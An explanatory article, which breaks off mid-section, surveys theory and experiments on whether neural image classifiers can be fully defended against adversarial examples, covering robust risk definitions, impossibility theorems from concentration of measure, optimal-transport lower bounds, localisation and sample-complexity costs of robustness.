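# Can neural networks be fully defended against adversarial examples? The theory of cost and impossibility

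## What would it mean to defend a network completely?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. In the familiar cases, which involve photographs, a person sees no difference between the altered picture and the original, but the network gives the altered one a different label, often with high confidence. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), two groups independently found an effective way to make such inputs in 2013, and researchers had shown similar tricks against spam filters in 2004. Many defences followed, but stronger attacks broke a large number of them.

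Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, wrote that it was still unclear whether a complete defence would prove "too computationally expensive or theoretically impossible", at least for neural networks in their current mathematical form. Because of this doubt, they didn't try to settle the question and instead studied attribution, which means working out from an attacked image which method produced it. Attackers who expect to leave a trail may hold back. Two years later Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still called resistance to small changes "largely unsolved", and NIST warned that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions".

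Showing that a complete defense is impossible is different from showing that it would require a lot of resources, and there is more than one kind of each result. Which kind a theorem establishes depends on what the attacker is allowed to do and what counts as a successful attack.

### A small attack, with numbers

A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label. The input might be an image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, which is stored as a list of 784 numbers from 0 (blank) to 1 (ink). A neural network combines these numbers in weighted sums, layer by layer, to produce one score for each possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples.

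The attacker's perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed under a stated distance. Two common choices are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of an image by 0.25, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.25 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.25 × √784 = 7. If the attacker shifts only one pixel by 0.25, both distances are 0.25. So a budget means little unless the distance is also given. For photographs, a typical ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

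In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple argument for why such small changes can have such large effects. The argument uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. The attacker moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every change shifts the total in the same direction. The total then moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With ε = 0.25, n = 784 and an illustrative m = 0.05, the total moves by 9.8. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and typically moves the total by only about 0.35 if all the weights are of size 0.05.

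Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% at ε = 0.25. People can still read the altered digits easily because each pixel remains close to either ink or no ink. A neural network's weights don't give the direction directly, so the attacker computes how the network's error changes with each pixel and uses the signs of those numbers. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, this changed a network's label for an image from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures.

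### Attackers and defenders

Computing those signs requires access to the inside of the network. A white-box attacker has that access and knows everything else about the system. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which is closer to most real situations. This restriction is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

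The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters just as much. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it, and restricted only by the threat model (the agreed budget and access). If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt again. This is the right test for a complete defence, but it is hard to run properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks but had failed to find the ones that worked.

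Adversarial training is the most direct defence. The trainer attacks the network during training and adds the attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a digit network's error rate on their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. It takes a lot of computation, because the trainer has to generate new attacks throughout training, and NIST notes that it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

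A certified defence provides a proof that no permitted change to a given input will alter the answer. One such technique, randomised smoothing, takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input. This vote gives a guaranteed ℓ2 radius for some inputs but not others. Formal verification analyses the network's computation directly, which takes a lot of computing time.

Attacks give an upper bound on how many images are safe, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose the attacks tried so far together break 45 of 100 images, and a certificate covers 30 correctly labelled ones. Then between 30 and 55 of the images are safe. A better attack may lower the upper bound, and a better proof may raise the lower one.

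### Robust risk

The quantity in between is the robust risk. Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling, d for the distance, and draw an input x at random from the distribution of inputs. Then

Risk(h, ε) = Pr[ there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ].

The robust risk is the probability that a random input has some permitted alteration that the classifier gets wrong. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary error rate. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk.

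Theorists usually call a classifier robust if its robust risk is below some small constant, commonly 1%, for inputs of each class. Because this standard allows some risk, an impossibility theorem that uses it is stronger than one that only rules out a risk of exactly zero.

The formula is strict in another way, though, because a network fails if a harmful x′ exists, even one that no real attacker could find. But it covers only changes within a fixed distance, and real attackers can also crop a picture or put a sticker on the object. Rando and colleagues describe robustness within such a ball as necessary but not sufficient for security. So a proof that nobody can defend the ball would also settle the wider question, while a perfect defence of the ball would leave much of it open.

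### Three definitions of a successful attack

The condition h(x′) ≠ c(x′) in the formula is a choice, and not everyone makes it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what it compares the classifier's new answer with:

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The attacker has changed the answer, whatever the truth may be.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the altered input as it now stands.
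- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer disagrees with the true label of the original.

The three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate network and an invisible change to a photograph, which is why Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

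The error-region and prediction-change definitions can give very different results in theorems. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, and the true label is 1 exactly when ten particular bits are all 1. A classifier that computes this rule is never wrong, so no attack on it can succeed under the error-region definition. Under the prediction-change definition, an attacker needs about five bit flips on average, according to a formula that Diochnos and colleagues prove, so the same classifier looks fragile.

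The opposite mismatch also occurs. Suppose the correct answer is 1 exactly when five particular bits are all 1, but the classifier answers 1 only when a hundred bits are all 1. The classifier almost always answers 0, and changing that answer takes about fifty flips on average, so it looks robust. But an attacker can make the answer wrong by switching on the five bits and flipping at most one more.

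Something similar can happen with real pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and reported "invalid data": attacked images whose original label may no longer fit. A network that disagrees with the old label of such an image may simply be right. (The study's human check involved only three people, so its estimate of how often this happens is rough.)

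The error-region definition is the natural default, because only it guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. The two papers below that map out the possibilities both open with the error-region formula, but their technical definitions compare the classifier's answer on the changed input with the class of the original input. This does little harm in their setting, because a classifier can meet the second standard only if the classes are far enough apart that a permitted change rarely moves an input from one to another.

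### Five worlds

Suppose every known classifier for some task has a high robust risk. Why might that be? Goodfellow and colleagues had part of the answer in 2014: a large enough network can represent practically any function, including one that resists attack, but nothing guarantees that training will find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, drew up a list of four mutually exclusive explanations. Later that year Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, noticed a missing case, in which somebody could hand over an exact description of a robust classifier and it would still take impossibly long to compute its answers. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, arranged all five as "worlds":

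1. No robust classifier exists, whatever the data and computing power.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but all of them are too slow to run.
3. A robust classifier exists and runs fast, but learning it takes too many training examples.
4. A fast robust classifier exists and a reasonable number of examples is enough to pin it down, but the computation that would find it takes too long.
5. Fast robust classifiers exist, and so does a fast way to train them on reasonable amounts of data. It may be that nobody has discovered it yet.

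A complete defense is strictly impossible only in World 1. Both groups argue against World 1 for everyday images because people seem to classify them robustly, with a low (though not zero) error rate. Worlds 2 and 4 are about computing time, where "too long" means that the time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input. If it grows exponentially, adding more computers barely helps. World 3 is about data, and the amount needed may be large but still obtainable. In World 5, the only obstacle is that we don't yet know how to build the defense.

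So "too computationally expensive" could mean World 2, World 4, or something this scheme does not capture. Degwekar and colleagues warn that their definitions of the worlds are coarse. They treat polynomial time as "efficient", but a polynomial-time algorithm can still need an impractical amount of compute. The 2024 CIFAR-10 study, for example, concluded from how existing training methods scale that reaching human-level robustness would take impractically large amounts of compute. That practical barrier is compatible with World 5.

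The worlds also describe individual tasks. Theorists have proved that Worlds 1 to 4 are possible by constructing artificial tasks that belong to each one. This doesn't establish whether classifying photographs of animals belongs to any of them.

### What "hard" means

To place a task in World 2 or World 4, someone has to argue that no fast algorithm exists, not even one that nobody has thought of yet. The strength of such an argument depends on the kind of hardness it relies on.

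A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on at least some instances. NP-hardness is the best-known evidence that a problem is hard in this sense. But it implies little about learning, because training data are drawn at random from a distribution, and the hard instances may almost never occur.

A problem is hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of *randomly drawn* instances. For a yes-or-no question, this can mean that no fast algorithm does noticeably better than a coin toss. The basic World 2 construction by Degwekar and colleagues requires a function that is hard on average, but it doesn't require cryptography.

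A cryptographic assumption is an unproved belief that a particular problem is hard on average in a way that can protect secrets. The weakest one in common use is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, since recovering the primes from the product seems to be very slow. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues relied on a more specific assumption, called quadratic residuosity, which says that without knowing the two primes, nobody can quickly tell which numbers are perfect squares in arithmetic modulo their product. Results of this type are conditional. If someone found a fast method for the underlying problem, the argument that robust learning is hard would no longer hold.

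## Does a robust classifier exist at all?

The case for World 1, in which no robust classifier exists, comes from geometry. An image made of thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and in many such spaces nearly every point lies close to every region of substantial size. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If a classifier gives the wrong label throughout such a region, almost every input is close to one that it mislabels.

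### Concentration of measure

A point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so if the point is random, each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size. On an ordinary globe (n = 3) that is 0.58, so the point may well be far from the equator. With n = 3,073 it is 0.018, so almost every point lies very near the equator. The same reasoning works whichever direction counts as north.

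If we enlarge the southern half of the sphere by adding every northern point within a distance of 0.05, the enlarged region covers about 52.5% of the surface on a globe and more than 99% when n = 3,073. Mathematicians call this region the ε-expansion of the original, here with ε = 0.05.

By the isoperimetric inequality, no region that covers at least half the sphere has a smaller expansion than a half-sphere does. So every such region, whether in one piece or scattered in fragments, also expands to cover more than 99% of the sphere.

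### The sphere theorem

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose that every input is a point on the sphere. The inputs of a class c follow some probability density, and V is the peak of that density relative to the uniform one. If V = 1, the class is spread evenly over the whole sphere. If V is large, some of the class is packed tightly. The classifier can be any rule that gives each point one label. Choose a class c whose label covers at most half the sphere. (There is always one, since two labels can't both cover more than half.)

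1. The rest of the sphere carries other labels. For inputs of class c it is the wrong-label region, and it covers at least half the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of this region is at least as large as that of a half-sphere, which covers at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface.
3. A safe input of class c has the right label and no wrong label within ε. It therefore lies outside the expansion, so all the safe points together cover at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface.
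4. The class can put at most V times the uniform probability on that area. A random input of class c is therefore misclassified or attackable with probability at least

1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

Here ε is a distance along the surface. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances between two points are never greater than this distance, so the theorem holds for them too.

With n = 3,073, the surface has 3,072 dimensions, the same as the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An ε of 0.05 is small compared with the distance between two random points on the sphere, which is about 1.4. The exponential is then exp(−3.84), or about 0.0215, and multiplying by √(π/8) gives 0.0135. If V = 1, at least 98.6% of the class is misclassified or attackable. If V = 100, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.35, which rules nothing out because a probability can't be negative.

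A V of 100 is not unusual. A class has that value if it is spread evenly over 1% of the sphere, and in this many dimensions a polar cap covering 1% of the sphere reaches to within 2.4 degrees of the equator.

The proof doesn't assume that the classifier is a neural network or that it makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. It does rely on the corrupted-instance definition of an attack, which compares the new answer with the true class of the original input. If the northern half of the sphere is one class and the southern half the other, a classifier that divides them at the equator is never wrong. The theorem still counts nearly every point as attackable, because a small step can move it across the equator and change the classifier's answer, even though the new answer is correct. Whether the theorem describes a defect therefore depends on whether small changes to real images alter what they show.

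### From the sphere to images

Pixels take values between 0 and 1, so images fill a cube, not a sphere. For the ℓ2 distance, Shafahi and colleagues gave a similar bound. A random input from a class whose label covers at most half the cube is misclassified or attackable with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the peak density of the class and the uniform distribution has U = 1. Their published statement has −2πε² in the exponent. In 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues pointed out that the proof only supports −πε², so the guarantee is weaker than it looked, though of the same kind. With U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is attackable or already misclassified. For a CIFAR-10 picture, ε = 1 means an average change of under five of the 255 brightness steps.

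Another version covers attackers who may change a few numbers by any amount. If the attacker changes k of the n numbers, the probability is at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). With U = 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture is enough to reach 99%.

For ℓ∞ attacks, which are the most common test, the cube theorem is nearly useless. The formula is the same as for ℓ2, and at the usual budget of 8/255 it gives a negative lower bound even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that some regions of the cube really do expand about that slowly under ℓ∞, so a better proof could not improve the bound much.

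The bigger difficulty is that U can be enormous. Suppose one class consists of bright pictures, in which every number is random but above 0.5, and the other of dark pictures, in which every number is below 0.5. Each class fills a share 2⁻ⁿ of the cube, so U is 2³⁰⁷² and the bound is useless at any small budget. Yet these classes are easy to defend. The average brightness of a bright picture is almost exactly 0.75, so a classifier that checks whether the average is above 0.5 withstands nearly any change of less than 0.24 per pixel.

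### Theorems with other assumptions

Several other groups used concentration of measure at about the same time, but they made different assumptions about the data and the classifier.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied artificial data on two concentric spheres, where the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. In high dimensions, a classifier that is wrong on even a small share of a sphere has an error near almost every point. But a rule that sets a threshold on distance from the centre, halfway between the spheres, is always right, and moving a point by less than half the gap cannot fool it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the result when they describe it as covering even an optimal classifier.

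Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues assumed that a smooth function turns lists of bell-curve random numbers into images, as some image generators do. Most of these lists lie close to any boundary that divides them into sizable groups, so a small change to the numbers can move an image into a different class. Because the function is smooth, that change alters the image only slightly. Every classifier is therefore vulnerable under this assumption, including a perfect one. The degree of vulnerability depends on the generator, and the argument fails if the function can jump abruptly from one kind of image to another.

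Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a theorem for any distribution that concentrates strongly enough, using the error-region definition. If a classifier makes some errors on ordinary inputs, then most inputs are near an error, even when the region of errors is small. The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, but no network trained on a realistic task is perfect.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) avoids assumptions about the data by counting every possible image equally. It links any two images that differ in a single number and applies an expansion argument to the resulting network. If a class contains at most half of all possible images 1,000 pixels square, the theorem implies that changing about 1,630 of the million pixels can move 99% of the images in that class out of it. The dependence on image size can't be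 improved by much. If a classifier adds up the brightness of a grey image of this size and compares the total with the midpoint, half the images in its darker class withstand any change to 123 pixels.

The title of that paper suggests a stronger result for photographs than the theorem proves. Almost all possible images look like static, so the 99% consists mostly of pictures that no camera would take. A network could label every photograph of a cat robustly and still satisfy the theorem, because those photographs are a negligible fraction of all the images it would label "cat".

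*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affects robustness and found that most of the mathematical derivations use simple, artificial distributions, such as uniform ones or mixtures of bell curves.

### Lower bounds from overlapping classes

We can also start from the data and ask how often an attacker could make two classes indistinguishable. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture are so close that the attacker can turn both into the same third picture. Whatever label a classifier gives that third picture, it will be wrong for at least one of the originals.

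*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turns this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes, such as cats and dogs. Optimal transport finds the best way to match one distribution with another. Here, the best matching pairs cat pictures with dog pictures so that the attacker can make the two pictures identical in as many pairs as possible. If C is the fraction of pairs in which the attacker can't, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack is (1 − C)/2.

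For example, suppose there are 100 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, and at most 30 separate cat-dog pairs can meet. Then C = 0.7 and the lowest possible error is 15%, which is 30 mistakes in 200 pictures, one for each pair. The bound applies to every classifier, even one that makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs, and some classifier reaches it.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes, where checking pairs of pictures isn't enough. Suppose there are three equally likely pictures, each from a different class. If an attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, the best classifier can still guess between two labels and be right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, the best classifier is right only a third of the time.

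Both groups compared the bounds with networks hardened by adversarial training. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the networks did worse than the bounds required, and that the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues found a much wider gap with many classes than with two. So a good part of these networks' failure isn't forced by overlap between pictures in the datasets.

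These calculations use a finite set of pictures, and a classifier can do better on a fixed set than on all the pictures it was drawn from, so the true lower limit may be higher. Dohmatob (2020) notes in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that the number of samples needed to estimate the transport cost accurately can grow exponentially with the dimension.

Dohmatob also derived bounds that don't require matching individual pictures. Suppose that 99% of each class lies within a distance r of the centre of that class, and that the centres are D apart. With a budget of D + 2r, an attacker can give any classifier an error of at least 49%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. But this budget is also large enough to turn almost any member of one class into almost any member of the other. Such a bound shows that no defence can withstand unlimited changes, but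 it has little bearing on changes too small to see.

### Localised data

If spread-out classes are indefensible, it is natural to ask what a defensible class looks like. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, answered with a pair of theorems. A class is localised if nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions n, at most some constant times exp(−nε). (Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which invites confusion with concentration of measure, an almost opposite condition.)

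Their first theorem shows that if some classifier has a low robust risk for ℓ2 changes of size ε, at least one class must be localised, and if the classes are equally common, all of them must be. The safe inputs of a class lie in the region that carries its label, at least ε from the edge. In high dimensions, trimming a layer of thickness ε from a region removes almost all of its volume. For example, a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions keeps about 10⁻⁶⁸ of its volume when its radius shrinks to 0.95. So if most of a class is safe, that part must fit into a tiny volume.

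Localisation alone isn't enough, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region, so the other theorem also assumes separation. If each class is localised and only a small share of it lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions, a robust classifier exists. It assigns to each class its own region plus a margin of ε, with some care where margins overlap.

Pal and colleagues give an example on the same sphere that Shafahi and colleagues used. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, so almost all of it is far away. A classifier with its boundary at distance 0.1 is vulnerable at ε = 0.01 only for the outermost tenth of the first class, or about 5% of all inputs. This does not contradict the sphere theorem, because the density of the first class is unbounded at the fixed point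 and V is therefore infinite.

Together, these results reduce the question of World 1 to whether real image classes are localised and far enough apart. They don't provide a way to find the robust classifier. A task can meet both conditions and still belong to one of the worlds in which the robust classifier is too slow to run or too hard to learn.

### Does higher resolution make defence harder?

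Shafahi and colleagues showed that larger images needn't be harder to defend, even though n is in the exponent of the sphere formula. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies the ℓ2 length of every image by b. They proved that the smallest perturbation that defeats every classifier also grows by exactly b. Anyone with a good classifier for the small images can use it on the large ones by averaging each block first, which shrinks an attacker's change by a factor of at least b. In the bound, the increase in the density U cancels the decrease in the exponential.

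Without adversarial training, networks became easier to fool when the digits were enlarged. With it, the perturbation they tolerated doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts. Networks for CIFAR-10 photographs were far more vulnerable than networks for digits enlarged to 56 × 56, although the inputs have nearly the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of photographs, which vary in more ways than digits do and so form less tightly packed classes.

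In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used more realistic pictures to test both localisation and the effect of resolution. They shrank high-resolution images to several sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content the same. They trained 192 networks to attack, one for each combination of four architectures, four defence settings (none, adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising), four resolutions and three datasets.

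To measure localisation, they drew the smallest box around the images of each class, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n. As n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially if λ stays constant, and faster if λ rises. The table shows the average λ for each dataset and the size of the changes an attacker needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. These sizes are converted from their figures for mean squared error.

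| Dataset | Task | λ, from 32 to 96 pixels wide | Typical change in brightness steps (of 255), from 64 to 400 pixels wide | Total ℓ2 change, from 64 to 400 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 15 kinds of vegetable seed | 0.80 → 2.91 | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 30 dishes | 0.82 → 2.27 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | which of 10 AI image generators made a picture | 1.28 → 2.70 | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

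The classes are strongly localised, and more so at higher resolution, which makes the cube theorem vacuous. With λ substituted in, the theorem's bound can be positive only when the mean squared change exceeds roughly λ/π. For the seed pictures at the lowest resolution, this means changing the pixels by about half the range from black to white.

The measurements of λ are rough. Estimating a box in thousands of dimensions takes more images than there are dimensions, so the researchers flipped, cropped and filtered each original to get at least 30,000 images per class. The seed images came from only 300 photographs per class, so the full range of possible seed pictures may fill a larger box. Still, the volume would have to be astronomically larger for the theorem to matter again. The box also doesn't show whether the classes are far enough apart, which is the other half of Pal and colleagues'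 requirement. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that question generally intractable for natural images.

Although the theorem no longer applied, attacks still needed a smaller change per pixel at higher resolution. For the best networks, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 on the food pictures and more than 20 on the AI-generated ones. The total ℓ2 change rose (last column of the table), but by much less than the 6.25-fold increase in width.

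Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks causes this. The averaging trick of Shafahi and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that it is a limit on all classifiers. A defender could shrink a 256-pixel seed picture to 64 pixels and classify it with the best 64-pixel network. An attacker would then need roughly nine times the mean squared change that fooled the best 256-pixel network. The defender would lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the shrinking step and the 64-pixel network would together form a 256-pixel classifier more robust than any that training produced.

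The same study covered targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. If every label covers a fixed share of the cube and the class densities stay bounded, the extra change needed to reach a chosen label becomes negligible as n grows. Localisation undermines the second assumption, so the theorem can't explain much about real pictures. In the experiments, choosing the label multiplied the required mean squared change by 3.8 on the smallest seed pictures and by 2.3 on the largest. On the AI-generated pictures, the factor didn't fall steadily and was 3.9 at the highest resolution.

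### What human vision proves

The most familiar argument against World 1 is that people already have the robustness that networks lack. The inevitability theorems apply to every rule for labelling images, including human judgement, so if people are robust on photographs, then photographs must violate the theorems' assumptions. Pal and colleagues reason this way and take human vision as a sign that natural images are localised.

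The argument from human vision is partly circular, because the correct label for most photographs is whatever people say it is. Under the error-region definition, a person whose judgment sets the correct label can't be wrong, so that person is perfectly robust by definition. The argument is informative only under the corrupted-instance definition, where it claims that small changes rarely alter what people see.

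That claim is plausible but hard to test. Nobody can compute how a brain's errors change with each pixel, so people have never faced the white-box attacks that broke so many published defences. Experiments with weaker methods give some reason to doubt the claim. Dai and Gifford cite work by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, who tested people under time limits, and by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone. They summarise it as finding that supposedly imperceptible perturbations may be perceptible and can influence how people classify images. However, results from hurried viewers are weak evidence about people who can look twice, and influencing some answers is much less than fooling people on nearly every picture.

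Dai and Gifford also apply their theorem to people. In their thought experiment, a person in a room sees every possible image and labels those that show something. Most images are static and get no label, so the labelled ones take up less than half the space, and the theorem applies: a small change would turn most of them into images that the person would leave unlabelled. Dai and Gifford illustrate this with line drawings. A line across a picture 1,000 pixels wide changes about a thousand of its million pixels, yet a few such lines can add a parachute to a photograph. That change is small by their measure, but anyone can see it. And the typical labelled image in the experiment shows something barely visible among the static, so its fragility isn't evidence that people lack robustness on clear photographs.

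Certified defences are better evidence than human vision that robust classifiers can exist. Pal and colleagues point out that researchers have built networks with non-trivial robustness guarantees on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These guarantees cover a substantial share of the images, which would be impossible if the datasets met the conditions under which nearly every input can be attacked at the same perturbation budgets.

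This rules out the most pessimistic reading of the theorems for ordinary images, but it doesn't show that a classifier could reach a robust risk of 1%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports that the best CIFAR-10 networks in 2024 classified nearly all ordinary images correctly, but barely more than 70% under ℓ∞ attack. None of the theorems above establishes how much of the remaining 30% any classifier could get right.

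## What does robustness cost in data, network size and accuracy?

A robust classifier for photographs, if one exists, may need far more training examples than an ordinary one, or a far larger network. It may also be less accurate on unaltered pictures. The proofs that robustness can have these drawbacks again use artificial tasks, so how far they apply to photographs depends on which features of those tasks produce the drawbacks.

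### A task that needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task with two classes, d dimensions and n training examples. One class is centred at a point θ and the other at −θ, and each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size. Each input is the centre of its class plus independent bell-curve noise in every coordinate.

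Suppose that d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a typical size of 4. A single coordinate is weak evidence of the class, but all 10,000 together are nearly conclusive. A learner who has seen one example of the first class can use its coordinates as weights. The learner multiplies each coordinate of a new input by the matching weight, adds up the results, and classifies the input by the sign of the total. For a new input of the first class, the total averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 1,700, so the sign is almost always right.

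An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.5 moves each one against the sign of its weight. Because the weights are mostly noise, their average size is about 3.3, so the attack lowers the total by about 16,500 and the classifier is nearly always wrong. If the learner averages 16 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks from 4 to 1 and their average size falls to about 1.2. The same attack then lowers the total by only about 5,800, and the classifier is still nearly always right.

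Schmidt and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. One example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%, but a robust risk of 1% at a fixed small budget ε requires on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. After a few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is small in every coordinate, because the noise hides most of the signal. An attacker can subtract this estimate from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second. As far as the learner can tell from the data, both classes then have the same centre, so any classifier is wrong about half the time. The attack stops working once the learner has enough examples to make the estimate larger than the budget.

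A small change to the task removes the need for extra examples. If every coordinate of every input is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can begin by rounding each value to the nearer of the two. This undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. Most pixels in handwritten digits are also almost black or almost white, and a rounding step reduced the number of training images that networks needed for robustness. Rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. There, adversarial training produced a network that withstood attacks on nearly all its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones, although it labelled 87% of new pictures correctly without an attack. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset may be too small.

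### Why data is unlikely to be the fundamental obstacle

Needing √d times as many training examples is a real burden, but it doesn't make robustness unattainable. In the paper that contains the first list of explanations, Bubeck and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of examples needed for many tasks. The bound applies when the learner has a list of N candidate classifiers, one of which is perfectly robust, and picks a candidate that makes no robust errors on the training examples.

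If a candidate's robust risk is above 1%, the probability that it makes no robust error on n random examples is below 0.99ⁿ. The probability that at least one such candidate in a list of N makes no robust error is therefore below N × 0.99ⁿ. If N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 69,000 examples reduce this bound to 1/3, and doubling N adds only 69 more. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of N. This remains true when even the best candidate has some robust risk δ. To get within δ′ of that risk, the learner needs on the order of (δ + δ′)/δ′² × log N examples.

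Any classifier that runs fast has a fairly short description, which limits how many such classifiers there can be. A network with s weights of 32 bits each is one of at most 2³²ˢ networks, so the logarithm of N is proportional to s. If a robust network of manageable size exists, the number of examples needed to identify it is therefore at most polynomial in the size of the input. This is the main reason to doubt that data is the fundamental obstacle. It doesn't make the search practical, because checking every candidate network would take exponential time.

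It doesn't make the amount of data small either. For a network with a million weights, the same calculation gives about 2.2 billion examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. But the calculation would give the same figure for ordinary learning, which needs far fewer examples in practice, so it is a poor guide to how many robust learning needs.

The argument fails if the robust classifier has no short description. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) contains a "No Free Robustness" theorem about such a case. Each input is a corner of a cube with d − 1 dimensions, plus one extra coordinate whose sign gives the label. A classifier that reads the extra coordinate is always right on ordinary inputs. An attacker can flip that sign, so a robust classifier has to determine the label from the corner alone, and the labels may follow any pattern. A perfectly robust classifier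 exists for every pattern, but the labels of some corners give no information about the labels of the others. With d = 31, there are about a billion corners.

### Learning with infinitely many rules

Counting candidates doesn't work for a class with infinitely many rules, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane, so learning theorists use the VC dimension instead. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some rule in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension, v, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For straight lines in a plane, v = 3, because lines can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any four points have a labelling that no line produces.

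In ordinary learning, a class can be learned from a limited number of examples, whatever the distribution, exactly when v is finite. The learner picks a rule from the class that fits the examples, and roughly v/η examples are enough to bring the error below η.

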